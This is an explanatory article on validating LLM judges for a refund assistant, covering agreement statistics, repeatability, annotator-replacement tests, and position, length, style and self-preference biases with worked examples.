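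| Benchmark | What the label records | Pairs | Lowest and highest kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Which chatbot answer an expert preferred, or a tie | 2,391 | 0.38 to 0.51 |
| JudgeBench | Which answer is objectively correct | 350 | 0.27 to 0.88 |
| RewardBench | Which answer is the better one of a chosen and a rejected answer | 2,981 | 0.62 to 0.90 |

The judges' ranking changed a lot from one benchmark to another. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, came fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to fifth. Eleven of the 21 judges moved by at least four places. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the steadiest of the strong judges, ranking first twice and second once.

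Part of this movement is noise. On MT-Bench, fifth and 17th place are only 0.035 of kappa apart, so small differences could easily have reversed their order. JudgeBench separates the judges much more clearly, and the gap there between Llama's kappa of 0.28 and MiniMax's 0.72 is too large to be luck. The two benchmarks also test different abilities. A judge can rely more on style when choosing the answer people like than when finding an error in a piece of mathematics, which requires following the mathematics.

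For a refund assistant, JudgeBench is probably the better guide to which models to try, because a false promise is a factual error. But neither benchmark covers the shop's policy or its customers, so neither can replace the 85 labelled answers.

The newest of these judges came out in March 2026, and stronger models have appeared since. Norman and colleagues also switched off or restricted private reasoning in the models that have it to keep the comparison even, and this may have made those models perform worse. Newer models haven't solved the basic problem, though. Of the validators tested on BLiMP in November 2026, Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, but it was only about as good as a single human judge at finding the faulty pairs.

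### Why 85% agreement became a kappa of 0.48

The headline finding of Norman and colleagues is the wide gap between percentage agreement and kappa on MT-Bench. They write that a judge with 85% agreement has a kappa of about 0.48, and they attribute the difference to chance, which they put at about one third because there are three possible labels (first answer, second answer, tie). The arithmetic doesn't work:

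(0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.78

Correcting for chance alone would reduce 85% agreement to 0.48 only if chance agreement were 71%, which is far too high for three roughly equally common labels.

Ties explain part of the gap between the 85% agreement and the kappa of 0.48. The 85% leaves out every pair that the human called a tie, while kappa evidently includes them. With chance agreement at one third, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to about 65% agreement on all pairs. Including the ties therefore lowers agreement by about 20 points, from 85% to 65%, and correcting for chance lowers it by another 17, to 0.48.

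Norman and colleagues don't give the share of ties, but the explanation works with a plausible one. If a judge matches people on 85% of the decided pairs and 20% of the ties, ties would have to make up about 30% of the data. Other results on MT-Bench are also consistent with the explanation. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's agreement with people fell from 85% to 66% when they counted ties. Calderon, Reichart and Dror used the same benchmark, with ties as a third label, in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). They found that the benchmark's experts agreed with one another 66% of the time, or 0.49 after correcting for chance.

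RewardBench is a useful comparison because its labels have no ties and chance agreement is one half. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with 95.6% of the labels, which should give a kappa of 0.91, and Norman and colleagues report 0.90. In Soumik's *Judging the Judges*, a study of ways to reduce bias, the best judge had 71.0% agreement and a kappa of 0.549. The 16-point gap between agreement and kappa is about what chance agreement would produce with three labels.

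The judges' kappas of 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench are real, but the experts themselves reach only 0.49, so these figures don't show that the judges are poor. Norman and colleagues are right that teams should report a figure corrected for chance, and their paper also shows how easily two figures can end up describing different sets of outputs. The shop would make the same mistake if it dropped its UNKNOWN verdicts when calculating agreement but counted them as errors when calculating kappa. The difference between the two figures would then mean very little, so the shop should calculate every figure on the same answers.

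### Repeating a verdict

Test-retest reliability measures whether a judge gives the same verdicts when it grades the same outputs again. Norman and colleagues ran 17 of their judges three to five times on each pair, with response caching turned off so that every run was new. Agreement between runs, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, averaged 0.94 on MT-Bench and 0.91 on JudgeBench.

That is much steadier than the judges in *Rating Roulette*, whose verdicts Haldar and Hockenmaier found "almost arbitrary in the worst case". Temperature probably explains some of the difference. Norman and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges repeated more than 95% of their verdicts at temperature 0 and as few as 70% at temperature 1. The type of verdict may also matter. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which repeated judgements on 29 tasks, found that judges often pick a winner between two answers even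 when their own average scores for them are nearly equal. Such a choice can easily change on the next run.

A judge can be highly repeatable and still be wrong. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, was the most repeatable judge in the Norman study, at 0.992. But it also had one of the lowest kappas on JudgeBench, 0.29, and strongly tended to prefer an answer because of its place in the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also highly repeatable and had a milder version of the same bias.

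Taking the majority of several verdicts therefore helps only against random flips. Suppose the refund judge passes a hint about an exception on 95% of runs. The majority of three runs will pass it 99% of the time. *LLM Judges as Raters* found the same with essay scores. For the cheaper judges, a single run at temperature zero already had a reliability of 0.90 to 1.00, but each judge was too strict or too lenient in its own way, and changing the temperature had little effect on how strict it was. The paper concludes that repeating the runs makes a biased estimate more precise but leaves it biased.

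Running the judge again on the same answers is still worthwhile before collecting more labels, because a judge whose verdict changes between runs on 15% of answers can't match human labels on nearly all of them.

### Whether the judge can take a grader's place

None of these figures shows how much agreement is enough. If the manager and the support lead agree with each other only 80% of the time, it makes little sense to demand 95% from the judge. Calderon and colleagues' Alternative Annotator Test checks whether the judge matches the group of human graders at least as well as one of its members does. It needs a set of outputs, usually 50 to 100, that at least three people have all labelled.

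Suppose a senior support agent joins the manager and the support lead, and all three grade the same 100 answers. The test then goes as follows.

1. Set the manager aside. For each answer, work out what share of the other two people gave the same grade as the judge, and what share gave the same grade as the manager.
2. Count the answers on which the judge's share is at least as high as the manager's, and those on which the manager's is at least as high as the judge's. Answers with equal shares count for both. Say the judge gets 88 and the manager 90.
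3. Choose an allowance for the judge's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues use 20 percentage points when the people are experts, 15 for trained annotators and 10 for crowdworkers.
4. Test whether the judge is behind by less than the allowance, using a paired t-test on the 100 differences. The judge is 2 points behind, with a standard error of 4.7 points, so with an allowance of 20 it clearly beats the manager.
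5. Do the same with the support lead and then with the senior agent set aside, correcting for the fact that three tests have three chances of a lucky result.
6. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the people, which here means two of the three.

The shop should set the allowance before it sees the results, because the allowance can decide the outcome. With 10 points instead of 20, the judge's result against the manager has a p-value of about 0.046, which is just significant in a single test but not significant after the correction for three.

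Calderon and colleagues tried six models from 2024 on ten datasets, including restaurant reviews, skin lesions and support for LGBT teenagers. On nine of the ten, at least one model passed the test with at least one type of prompt. No model passed on MT-Bench, although GPT-4o matched the experts' majority choice on 68% of pairs, slightly more often than the experts matched one another. When people disagree a lot and the sample is small, the test has little statistical power, so failing it doesn't prove that a judge is worse than a person.

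The MT-Bench result is relevant to a warning from Chrome for Developers that a judge "cannot be more aligned than the humans who built it". A judge can't be better than its standard, but when the standard is the majority label of several people, the judge can match it more often than any one of those people does. Calderon and colleagues prove that, by their measure, the best possible judge always gives the majority's label.

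The basic test has a serious weakness for the shop, because it can approve a judge that calls every answer good. Suppose three graders are each right 95% of the time, their errors are independent, and 90% of the answers are good. Such a judge would be only about 4.5 points behind each grader on average, well within the allowance for experts, so with 100 answers it would very likely pass the test. The same weakness shows in the published results for a set of graded summaries, where a model called Mistral came out ahead of GPT-4o even though its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the experts', compared with 0.54 for GPT-4o. Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to unbalanced labels and offer a modified test for such data.

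*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor that handles this better. The test draws three human labels for each output, replaces one at random with the judge's, and compares agreement in the mixed group with agreement among the people alone. It repeats this on many random resamples of the outputs, and the judge passes if disagreement grows by no more than a tenth in at least 95% of the resamples. Because the test corrects agreement for chance, the judge that approves every output would fail badly. In the example above, agreement would drop from about 0.61 to 0.26.

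The new test also doesn't need the same people to label every output. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people each rated only ten pairs, too few for the original test to give a useful result for any one person. Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%), and in 95 (47%) when each judge used whichever of five prompting methods worked best for it. About 100 outputs were often enough for the test. Omar and colleagues advise against using it where people's agreement, corrected for chance, is below 0.2, because there is then too little shared opinion to preserve.

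Trying several prompts and keeping the best one makes a judge more likely to pass. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) applied the original test to the grading of students' answers in economics and medicine. At least one combination of model and prompt passed for 90 of 103 grading criteria, but the researchers had tried about 56 combinations for each criterion, and only 42% of all combinations passed. They present the 90 as an upper limit. A team that selects its judge this way should repeat the test on fresh labels, as it would after any other revision.

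Both tests show less than the shop needs to know. If all three graders tend to miss a confident false claim that a refund has gone out, a judge that misses it too can pass. A judge that is as good as a typical grader may still let through 30% of the bad answers, so the shop still needs the table of counts. The test is worth the cost of a third grader mainly when the criterion is a matter of opinion, such as whether an explanation is clear, and nobody knows what level of agreement to expect.

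### Two lists of checks

Norman and colleagues end with a list of the minimum checks to make before using a judge. Google published its own three-part method in October 2026. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026), an article on the trade site IT Brief, describes that method.

| Check | Norman and colleagues | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people | Corrected for chance, on at least two benchmarks of different kinds | Corrected for chance, against experts' decisions |
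| Repeat runs | At least three, at temperature zero | Several passes over the same output, measuring how much the scores vary |
| Order of answers | Every pair in both orders | A known bias, but no separate part of the method |
| More than one judge | Not on the list | A separate judge for each criterion, and at least two models on the same output |

The lists agree on the most important point. Google warns, as Lagonsin reports, that a lenient judge can look accurate on a test set in which most items are valid, which is the 88% problem again. Google also says that large swings in scores suggest an ambiguous rubric. To keep teams from trusting stability too much, Norman and colleagues tell them to check that any judge with a reliability above 0.95 isn't strongly swayed by the order of the answers.

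They differ most on using several models. Google suggests that agreement between models can help a team notice when its grading is getting worse, before people check it. This works if one judge changes and the other doesn't. But two models can miss the same faults, and the three-model panel on BLiMP still missed almost nine in ten of the faulty pairs. A second judge is a cheap way to notice changes between human checks, but the shop would still need fresh human labels to find out what both judges miss.

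Neither list includes the number of bad answers the result is based on. The shop should add it to the report on its finished judge, which might read: "Sensitivity 0.90 (0.83 to 0.94, from 100 good answers); specificity 0.70 (0.60 to 0.78, from 100 bad answers); final labels not used for revision."

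## Bias from the order, length and style of answers

The specificity of 0.70 in that report is an average, and the judge's specificity may differ widely between kinds of answer. Suppose 50 of the 100 bad answers are short and 50 are long, and the judge catches 40 of the short ones but only 30 of the long ones. The engineer then compares two drafts of the assistant's prompt. Both drafts produce good answers for 80% of customers, but one produces short answers and the other long ones. If the judge's sensitivity is 0.90 for both, it passes 76% of the short answers (0.90 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20) and 80% of the long ones (0.90 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.20). The shop would choose the draft with longer answers, even though both drafts produce good answers equally often.

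A judge with a high overall score can still be weak at detecting a particular type of error. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven judges in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, using pairs of answers in which one contained a planted error of a known type. On 245 hard pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right more often than the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 (89.7% against 80.5%). But when the error was a missing qualification, Sonnet was right on only 59.2% of pairs, 11.3 points behind Haiku.

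### Position bias

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. To test for it, a team grades every pair of answers twice, reversing their order the second time. Suppose the engineer runs this test on 100 refund questions, pairing the old draft's answer to each with the new draft's, and the judge has to pick a winner each time.

| The judge's choice in the two orders | Pairs | Wins for the answer placed first |
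|---|---|---|
| New draft's answer both times | 45 | 45 |
| Old draft's answer both times | 35 | 35 |
| Whichever answer came first | 16 | 32 |
| Whichever answer came second | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 112 of 200 |

The winner changed with the order in 20 of the 100 pairs. The answer placed first won 112 of 200 gradings, or 56%. The order would be enough to reverse the shop's decision. If the engineer had graded each pair only once, the new draft would have won 61 to 39 when placed first and lost 49 to 51 when placed second.

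The engineer needs both the number of changed verdicts and the distance from one half. If 10 of the 20 changes had favoured the first answer and 10 the second, the distance would be zero, but a fifth of the pairs would still have no stable winner. MiniMax M2.7, one of the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested, had a distance of only 0.020 on MT-Bench but changed 18% of its verdicts. It was the least repeatable of the 17 judges they ran several times, so many of those changes were probably random. Grading some pairs twice in the same order shows how many changes to expect from chance.

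In a small test, an apparent bias can also be luck. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4.1-mini favoured the first answer on 17 of 29 questions, which could easily be luck. GPT-4o-mini favoured it on 21, which is probably too many to be luck. In the refund example, 16 of the 20 changes favour the first answer. Luck alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in 85.

Position bias badly affected early language model judges. Norman and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues' *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023) and a 2024 study by Shi and colleagues, which found that reversing the order of the answers changed between 25% and 50% of verdicts. Shi and colleagues also found more position bias when the two answers were closer in quality, as answers from two drafts of one prompt usually are.

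The 2026 figures vary widely between judges. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues measured distances from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the steadiest judge, to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the same family as Gemini 2.5 Pro, was at 0.125. The median share of changed verdicts rose from 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on the harder pairs of JudgeBench, and GPT-4o-mini's share rose from 13% to 38%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed only about 2% of their verdicts on JudgeBench.

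These distances are safer to use for ranking than as exact measurements. In the refund example, a distance of 0.192 would require at least 38% of the verdicts to change, but Norman and colleagues report 19% for Qwen. The way they count ties may explain the difference.

A judge can also pass an easy test for position bias and fail a harder one. Soumik showed five judges two identical answers and found a bias of at most 0.04, even for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A judge that is allowed to declare a tie will usually do so when the answers are identical, so this test is weak evidence about answers that differ slightly. Position bias also depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a distance of only 0.041 on MT-Bench, but on the graded summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), the order affected 908 of its comparisons. It chose the second summary both times in 794 of those and the first both times in one.

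The layout of the prompt can reverse which position a judge favours. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare summaries of 200 science articles from the *Guardian*. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek V3.1 chose whichever summary came first in both orders for 52% of pairs, and whichever came second for 1%. When the article came after them, the figures were 7% and 26%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge tended to favour the summary next to the article. The shop should therefore run its test with the exact prompt it will use, and repeat the test if an engineer moves the policy text from the top to the bottom.

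### What grading in both orders cures

Grading in both orders removes the advantage of going first but takes twice as many judgments. If each of the 20 unstable refund pairs counts as half a win for each draft, the new draft wins 55 to 45. But the engineer still doesn't know which answer is better in those 20 pairs. Biases from length and style also remain, because swapping the order doesn't change the answers themselves.

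To reduce the number of unstable pairs, Zarei and colleagues let the judge call two summaries equal and had it analyse each one in writing before choosing. Together, these changes cut disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65% in all eight combinations, compared with grading the same criteria without either change. Offering "equal" without the analysis was less reliable. When judges gave only an overall preference, it increased disagreement in six of the eight combinations. With both changes, the judge called the summaries equal in both orders in 51% to 67% of comparisons and chose the same winner both times in only 9% to 29%. So many ties may be right for closely matched summaries, but the researchers had no human labels to check them against.

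Single-output grading avoids bias from the order of answers, but *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that the order of the options in the rubric can also bias a judge. Swapping two answers does not correct this bias. The refund judge's prompt always lists PASS before FAIL, so the engineer should reverse them once and check whether the pass rate changes.

### Length bias

Length bias is a judge's tendency to favour longer answers beyond what their quality warrants. It is hard to measure because longer answers are often better. For example, an answer about a refund that gives the reason and the date is longer than one that gives neither, and a good judge should prefer the longer one.

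Dubois and colleagues introduced the best-known correction in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), for a benchmark that reports how often a judge prefers one model's answers to another's. Their method models the judge's preference as a function of the difference in length, then predicts what the judge would choose if both answers were equally long, as *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) explains. The shop could do this with a logistic regression, which predicts the probability of one of two outcomes. In its simplest form,

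log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × (extra words in the new draft's answer)

where *p* is the probability that the judge prefers the new draft's answer. The software finds the values of *a* and *b* that best fit the verdicts. Suppose it finds *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.02. When the new answer is 40 words longer, the right-hand side is 0.9 and *p* is 71%. With no extra words, *p* is 52%. Most of the new draft's lead therefore went with its length.

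The regression doesn't measure whether the extra words were useful. If the new draft is longer because it explains the decision, length control removes credit that the draft deserves. To check for this, the shop can fit the same equation to human verdicts on the same pairs. If *b* is 0.02 for the judge and 0.005 for people, the judge rewards length four times as strongly as people do. The method also needs pairs with different gaps in length. If every new answer were exactly 40 words longer, the software couldn't separate *a* from *b*.

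Norman and colleagues used a simpler measure, the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length between the two answers. The correlation was 0.0103 or less for all 21 judges on MT-Bench. They conclude that length bias has become much smaller under standard pairwise prompts, but warn that they tested only one prompt and one measure.

This measure may well have been unable to detect the bias. People also tend to prefer longer answers, as Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers did until the answers became repetitive. A judge that agrees with people on about 85% of decided pairs should share some of that preference even if it has no bias of its own, so a correlation near zero for every judge is surprising.

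The way Norman and colleagues matched lengths to verdicts might explain their near-zero correlations. Suppose a judge always picks the longer answer. It picks the first answer when the longer one comes first, and the second after the two are swapped. If the software records which position won but keeps the original difference in length for both gradings, the two results cancel and the correlation is exactly zero. The researchers don't state how they handled this. Their values are also oddly small, since with 2,391 pairs chance alone would typically give a correlation of about 0.02 in either direction.

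Soumik tested five of the same judges more directly. For 50 questions, a model expanded short answers from an average of 64 words to 178 without adding facts. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one. The last column of the table gives the same kind of score for formatting.

| Judge | Distance from one half (Norman and colleagues) | Length correlation (Norman and colleagues) | Preference for padded answers (Soumik) | Preference for formatted answers (Soumik) |
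|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.002 | 0.0025 | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.008 | 0.0035 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 0.045 | 0.0031 | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.057 | 0.0011 | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 0.0009 | +0.24 | +0.72 |

Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly preferred padding, although their correlations are close to zero. The small negative scores for Claude and GPT-4o could be due to chance, since there were only 50 pairs. Soumik also cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length, and all five judges preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time. So the judges could recognise a more complete answer, although some also rewarded filler.

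Zarei and colleagues found that the longer summary won 74% of decided pairs, although the winner was on average only 13 or 14 words longer than the loser. The correlation between length and winning was about 0.25. The researchers then made every summarising model rewrite its summary until a word counter put it within 10% of a target length. The average gap between winner and loser shrank to about one word, and the longer summary won 57%. Some of the original 74% may reflect real quality, because a longer summary can include more of the article.

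A shared length limit works for a benchmark of summaries, but the shop can't shorten the assistant's answers for the judge and then send customers the long ones. It can instead test whether padding affects the judge's verdicts. The engineer adds two polite but empty sentences to 50 answers that human graders have failed, and counts how many the judge now passes.

Padding probably matters less when one answer has a definite error than when both are acceptable and little else separates them. Li and colleagues padded the wrong answer in each pair to about twice its length, and most judges still scored above 90% on most tests on the full set of 2,092 questions.

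### Formatting, confidence and authority

Researchers measure the effect of style by rewriting an answer without changing its content and checking whether the verdict changes. In Soumik's formatting test, one answer used Markdown, a notation for headings, bullet points and bold text, and the other gave the same content in plain prose. Each pair appeared in both orders, so position can't explain the preferences in the table. These preferences were strongest for mathematics and factual questions and weakest for creative writing.

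Markdown may simply be easier to read, so Soumik and a volunteer also compared 30 of the pairs. They chose the Markdown version 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, and the other four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Two people are too few to settle how much readers like Markdown, and these two agreed on only 53% of the pairs. Still, choosing Markdown 97% of the time is too strong a preference for a matter of taste.

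Soumik suggests giving all answers the same formatting before judging them. If formatting matters to customers, the shop can grade it separately, using what customers see. For example, they would see stray asterisks in a chat window that doesn't display Markdown.

Confident wording can also raise a grade. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 research papers in a more confident and a more cautious style, with instructions to leave the scientific content unchanged. Six language models then reviewed the papers and consistently favoured confident wording. Making the English sound more or less like a native speaker's had a much smaller effect, which varied between models.

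Part of that result may be a penalty for excessive caution. The cautious versions had 13.6 hedging expressions per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the confident versions. They also scored lower on an automatic check of whether they kept the original meaning. Adding many hedges can weaken the claim itself, so the reviewers may have reacted to slightly different content.

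Human labels are a weak safeguard against this bias, because a confident tone seems to sway people too. For claims about refunds, the shop's records are a better check.

Authority can have a similar effect. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), researchers asked a language model to assess business models and added one sentence to the prompt saying that Peter Thiel, Elon Musk or an unknown person backed the business. The famous names moved the language model's assessments by 12 to 13 percentage points. A refund answer that cites "section 4.2 of our policy" might score higher for the same reason, even if the policy has no such section.

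Experiments that add references to answers need care, because the rewrite can change more than the references. A test set by Chen and colleagues (2024) has two answers to each of 142 questions, with versions that add references or richer formatting. *VoirDire* (2026), which reuses those versions, notes that they can also rephrase or expand the original answer. A higher score might then come from the extra length.

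Polish can also raise the grade on an unrelated criterion, which is a form of the halo effect. Grading each criterion in a separate request reduces this effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* measured halo as the correlation between a judge's scores on different criteria that the essays' own quality doesn't explain. When it tested separate requests with six cheaper judges, the median halo in their essay scores fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six improved.

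The refund judge already grades promises separately, and its prompt includes an instruction to ignore tone and length. To test whether that instruction works, the engineer can rewrite 50 bad answers in a warmer, more confident style while keeping each false promise. If the judge catches 35 of the originals but only 28 of the rewrites, the change in style alone has lowered its specificity from 0.70 to 0.56.

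### Comparing the remedies

Soumik compared several remedies on 400 pairs from MT-Bench and 200 from LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing. Each cell gives the percentage agreement with the human labels, first on MT-Bench and then on LLMBar. In the combined method, the judge sees the answers in both orders, reasons step by step and scores five criteria.

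| Judge | Simple prompt, one order | Simple prompt, both orders | Step-by-step reasoning, one order | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 / 83.5 | 66.7 / 76.0 | 66.2 / 83.5 | 65.5 / 76.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 / 74.0 | 58.8 / 70.0 | 65.2 / 87.0 | 69.5 / 78.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 / 73.4 | 66.5 / 62.3 | 65.4 / 76.4 | 65.7 / 65.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 / 66.5 | 68.0 / 60.0 | 66.0 / 70.5 | 69.5 / 53.5 |
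| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 / 80.0 | 68.2 / 78.5 | 65.5 / 83.0 | 71.0 / 81.0 |

Judging each pair in both orders raised agreement with human labels on MT-Bench but lowered it on LLMBar for every judge. Much of this difference arises because Soumik records a tie when a judge's two verdicts disagree. People called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs ties, so the extra ties could match their labels. In LLMBar one answer is always better, so every tie is an error. A team that knows one answer must be right should send pairs with conflicting verdicts to a person instead of recording ties.

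Step-by-step reasoning never lowered agreement on either benchmark, which made it the safest choice. On MT-Bench, only three gains remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons: Claude improved with step-by-step reasoning, and both Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash improved with the combined method. The judges date from 2024 and 2025, and models that already reason before answering may gain less.

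Bias sometimes increased even when agreement improved. The combined method raised Claude's agreement on MT-Bench by 11.5 points, but it also raised Claude's preference for Markdown from 0.68 to 0.73 and moved its preference for padded answers from −0.12 to +0.14. Step-by-step reasoning reduced Claude's preference for Markdown to 0.49, but moved GPT-4o's preference for padded answers from −0.04 to +0.26. No remedy reduced length bias in every judge, so a team has to repeat the bias tests after changing the prompt.

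*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* corrects the judge's confidence after grading. If a judge is calibrated, people prefer the first answer in 80% of the pairs where the judge is 80% sure that answer is better. The method, CaLLM, is designed to calibrate the judge within many groups of pairs at once, such as pairs in which the first answer is longer.

1. The judge compares two answers once and states how likely the first is to be better.
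2. A language model, which was the judge itself in the main tests, turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its content and wording. The software takes the difference between the two lists and compresses it.
3. A correction model learns from human preferences where the judge's confidence is too high or too low, then adjusts its confidence on new pairs.

The researchers tested CaLLM on five datasets of between 709 and 73,900 comparisons, with Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open model from Meta, as the judge. They always tested the correction on questions that weren't used to train it. In the median case, CaLLM cut the error associated with position by 64% and the error associated with length by 60%. The best results from the other methods, which included averaging both orders and Dubois and colleagues' length control, were 36% and 22%. CaLLM raised accuracy by 4.6 percentage points on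 average. When the researchers also gave the correction model information about which answer was longer, the length error fell by another 32% on average.

Their measure counts any mismatch between the judge's confidence and people's choices within a group, so a judge that is overconfident about everything scores badly even if order and length never influence it. This partly explains why averaging the two orders helped so little. CaLLM also learns to match human preferences, so if people favor longer answers or a confident tone, the corrected judge will too.

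CaLLM needs far more labels than the shop has. Its gains were largest on the largest datasets, and the remaining position error was 13.4% on the smallest dataset, compared with 2.8% on the largest. The shop can still use its 100 good and 100 bad answers to calculate sensitivity and specificity separately for short and long answers, and for plain and formatted ones. Groups of 50 give only rough estimates, but a gap such as 40 bad answers caught in one length group and 30 in the other is reason enough to label more long answers before comparing a brief draft with a wordy one.

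## Favouring related models and passing bad answers

The shop can also split its labelled answers by the model that wrote them to check for self-preference, which is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs, or those of related models, beyond what their quality warrants. If the shop is thinking of moving its assistant from one company's model to another's, and the judge comes from one of those companies, this bias might lead it to choose the wrong assistant. The bias matters less when an engineer is only rewording a prompt, because both drafts run on the same model and should be affected about equally.

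### Deserved and undeserved preference

An early explanation for why judges favour their own writing was that they recognise it. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles. They showed each model one of its own summaries beside another model's or a person's, and asked in separate prompts which was better and which it had written. GPT-4 identified its own text 73.5% of the time. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 in ways that changed how well they recognised their own summaries, self-preference rose and fell with recognition. The researchers had no human grades to check whether these preferences were justified. But when two models judged each other's summaries against their own, each tended to favour its own, so at least one of them must have been wrong.

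That still doesn't show how much of the preference was undeserved, because a strong model writes better answers than a weak one and even a fair judge would often choose them. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore used mathematics, multiple-choice questions and programming tasks, where an answer key or a test run shows which answer is right. Eleven open models compared their own answers with those of seven other models.

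On the mathematics problems, the largest judge, Qwen2.5-72B, looked fair by one measure and badly biased by another. When only one of the two answers was right and the judge chose its own, that choice was correct 97% of the time. But when only the other model was right, the judge still chose its own answer 86% of the time. Both figures are possible because Qwen's answer was seldom the wrong one. For example, if its answer was right in 96 of 100 such pairs and wrong in four, it could choose its own answer in all 96 and in three or four of the rest.

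Even the 86% may not be self-preference. A judge that got a problem wrong may choose a wrong answer to it whichever model wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The study kept the competing answer the same and measured how much the judge's probability of choosing the wrong answer changed. For open-ended tasks, which have no answer key, it used other models' judgements to decide which answer was worse. The middle column of this table follows from the two figures the paper reports.

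| Judge and task | Chooses its own worse answer | Chooses another model's worse answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 32.9% | 37.6% | −4.7 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, multiple-choice knowledge questions | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 32B, following instructions | 22.3% | 10.4% | +11.9 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 points |

This control removed an average of 89.6% of the self-preference in such experiments. GPT-4 even chose its own worse summaries less often than other models' worse summaries, though this result comes from only 59 examples. But the average includes many small models, and on the knowledge questions, about a third of the original self-preference remained for both Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B. Self-preference is therefore much smaller than in the early figures, but the control doesn't remove it from the largest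 models tested.

Evidence is mixed on whether asking the judge to reason before choosing reduces self-preference. Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers substantially less often when they reasoned first. Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent benefit with the control in place, and reasoning seemed to make self-preference worse in the Qwen models.

### Judges from the same family

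Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, studied the related case in which a judge grades another model from its own family. They used a large and a small model from each of four open families, and no judge graded its own text. They compared the support one family's answers got from the same-family judge with the support those same answers got from the other three judges. They used the same answers because a judge can also support its own family more often than the other three when that family writes better answers. The figures below are in percentage points, and two in the middle column come from the published support rates.

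| Family | Own family compared with other families, same judge | Same-family judge compared with other judges, same answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | +16.0 | +7.6 |
| Gemma 2 | +5.7 | +8.4 |
| Llama 3.1 | +5.6 | +3.4 |
| Yi 1.5 | −0.4 | +7.6 |

Qwen and Yi have the same bias when the answers are held fixed. The obvious measure shows a strong bias in Qwen and none in Yi. Yi's answers were the weakest of the four, which hid the extra support from its judge.

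Two people also compared 400 pairs without knowing which models had written the answers. They agreed on 266 (a kappa of 0.48), which makes their choices a noisy standard, and taking those choices into account hardly changed the same-family effect. The older judge models were also poor judges, changing their choice in 55% of pairs when the order of the answers changed. The size of the effect may not carry over to current models.

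A written rubric may not stop judges from favouring models from their own family. Awuni and colleagues cite *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) as finding that they still do.

### Familiar text, shared training data and labels

One likely cause is that judges favour text they find easy to predict. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, so researchers can measure how predictable an answer is to the judge. In the four-family experiment, answers from the judge's own family were about twice as probable, word for word, as answers from other families. When the researchers controlled for predictability, the same-family effect shrank by 61%. This is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that predictability causes the preference.

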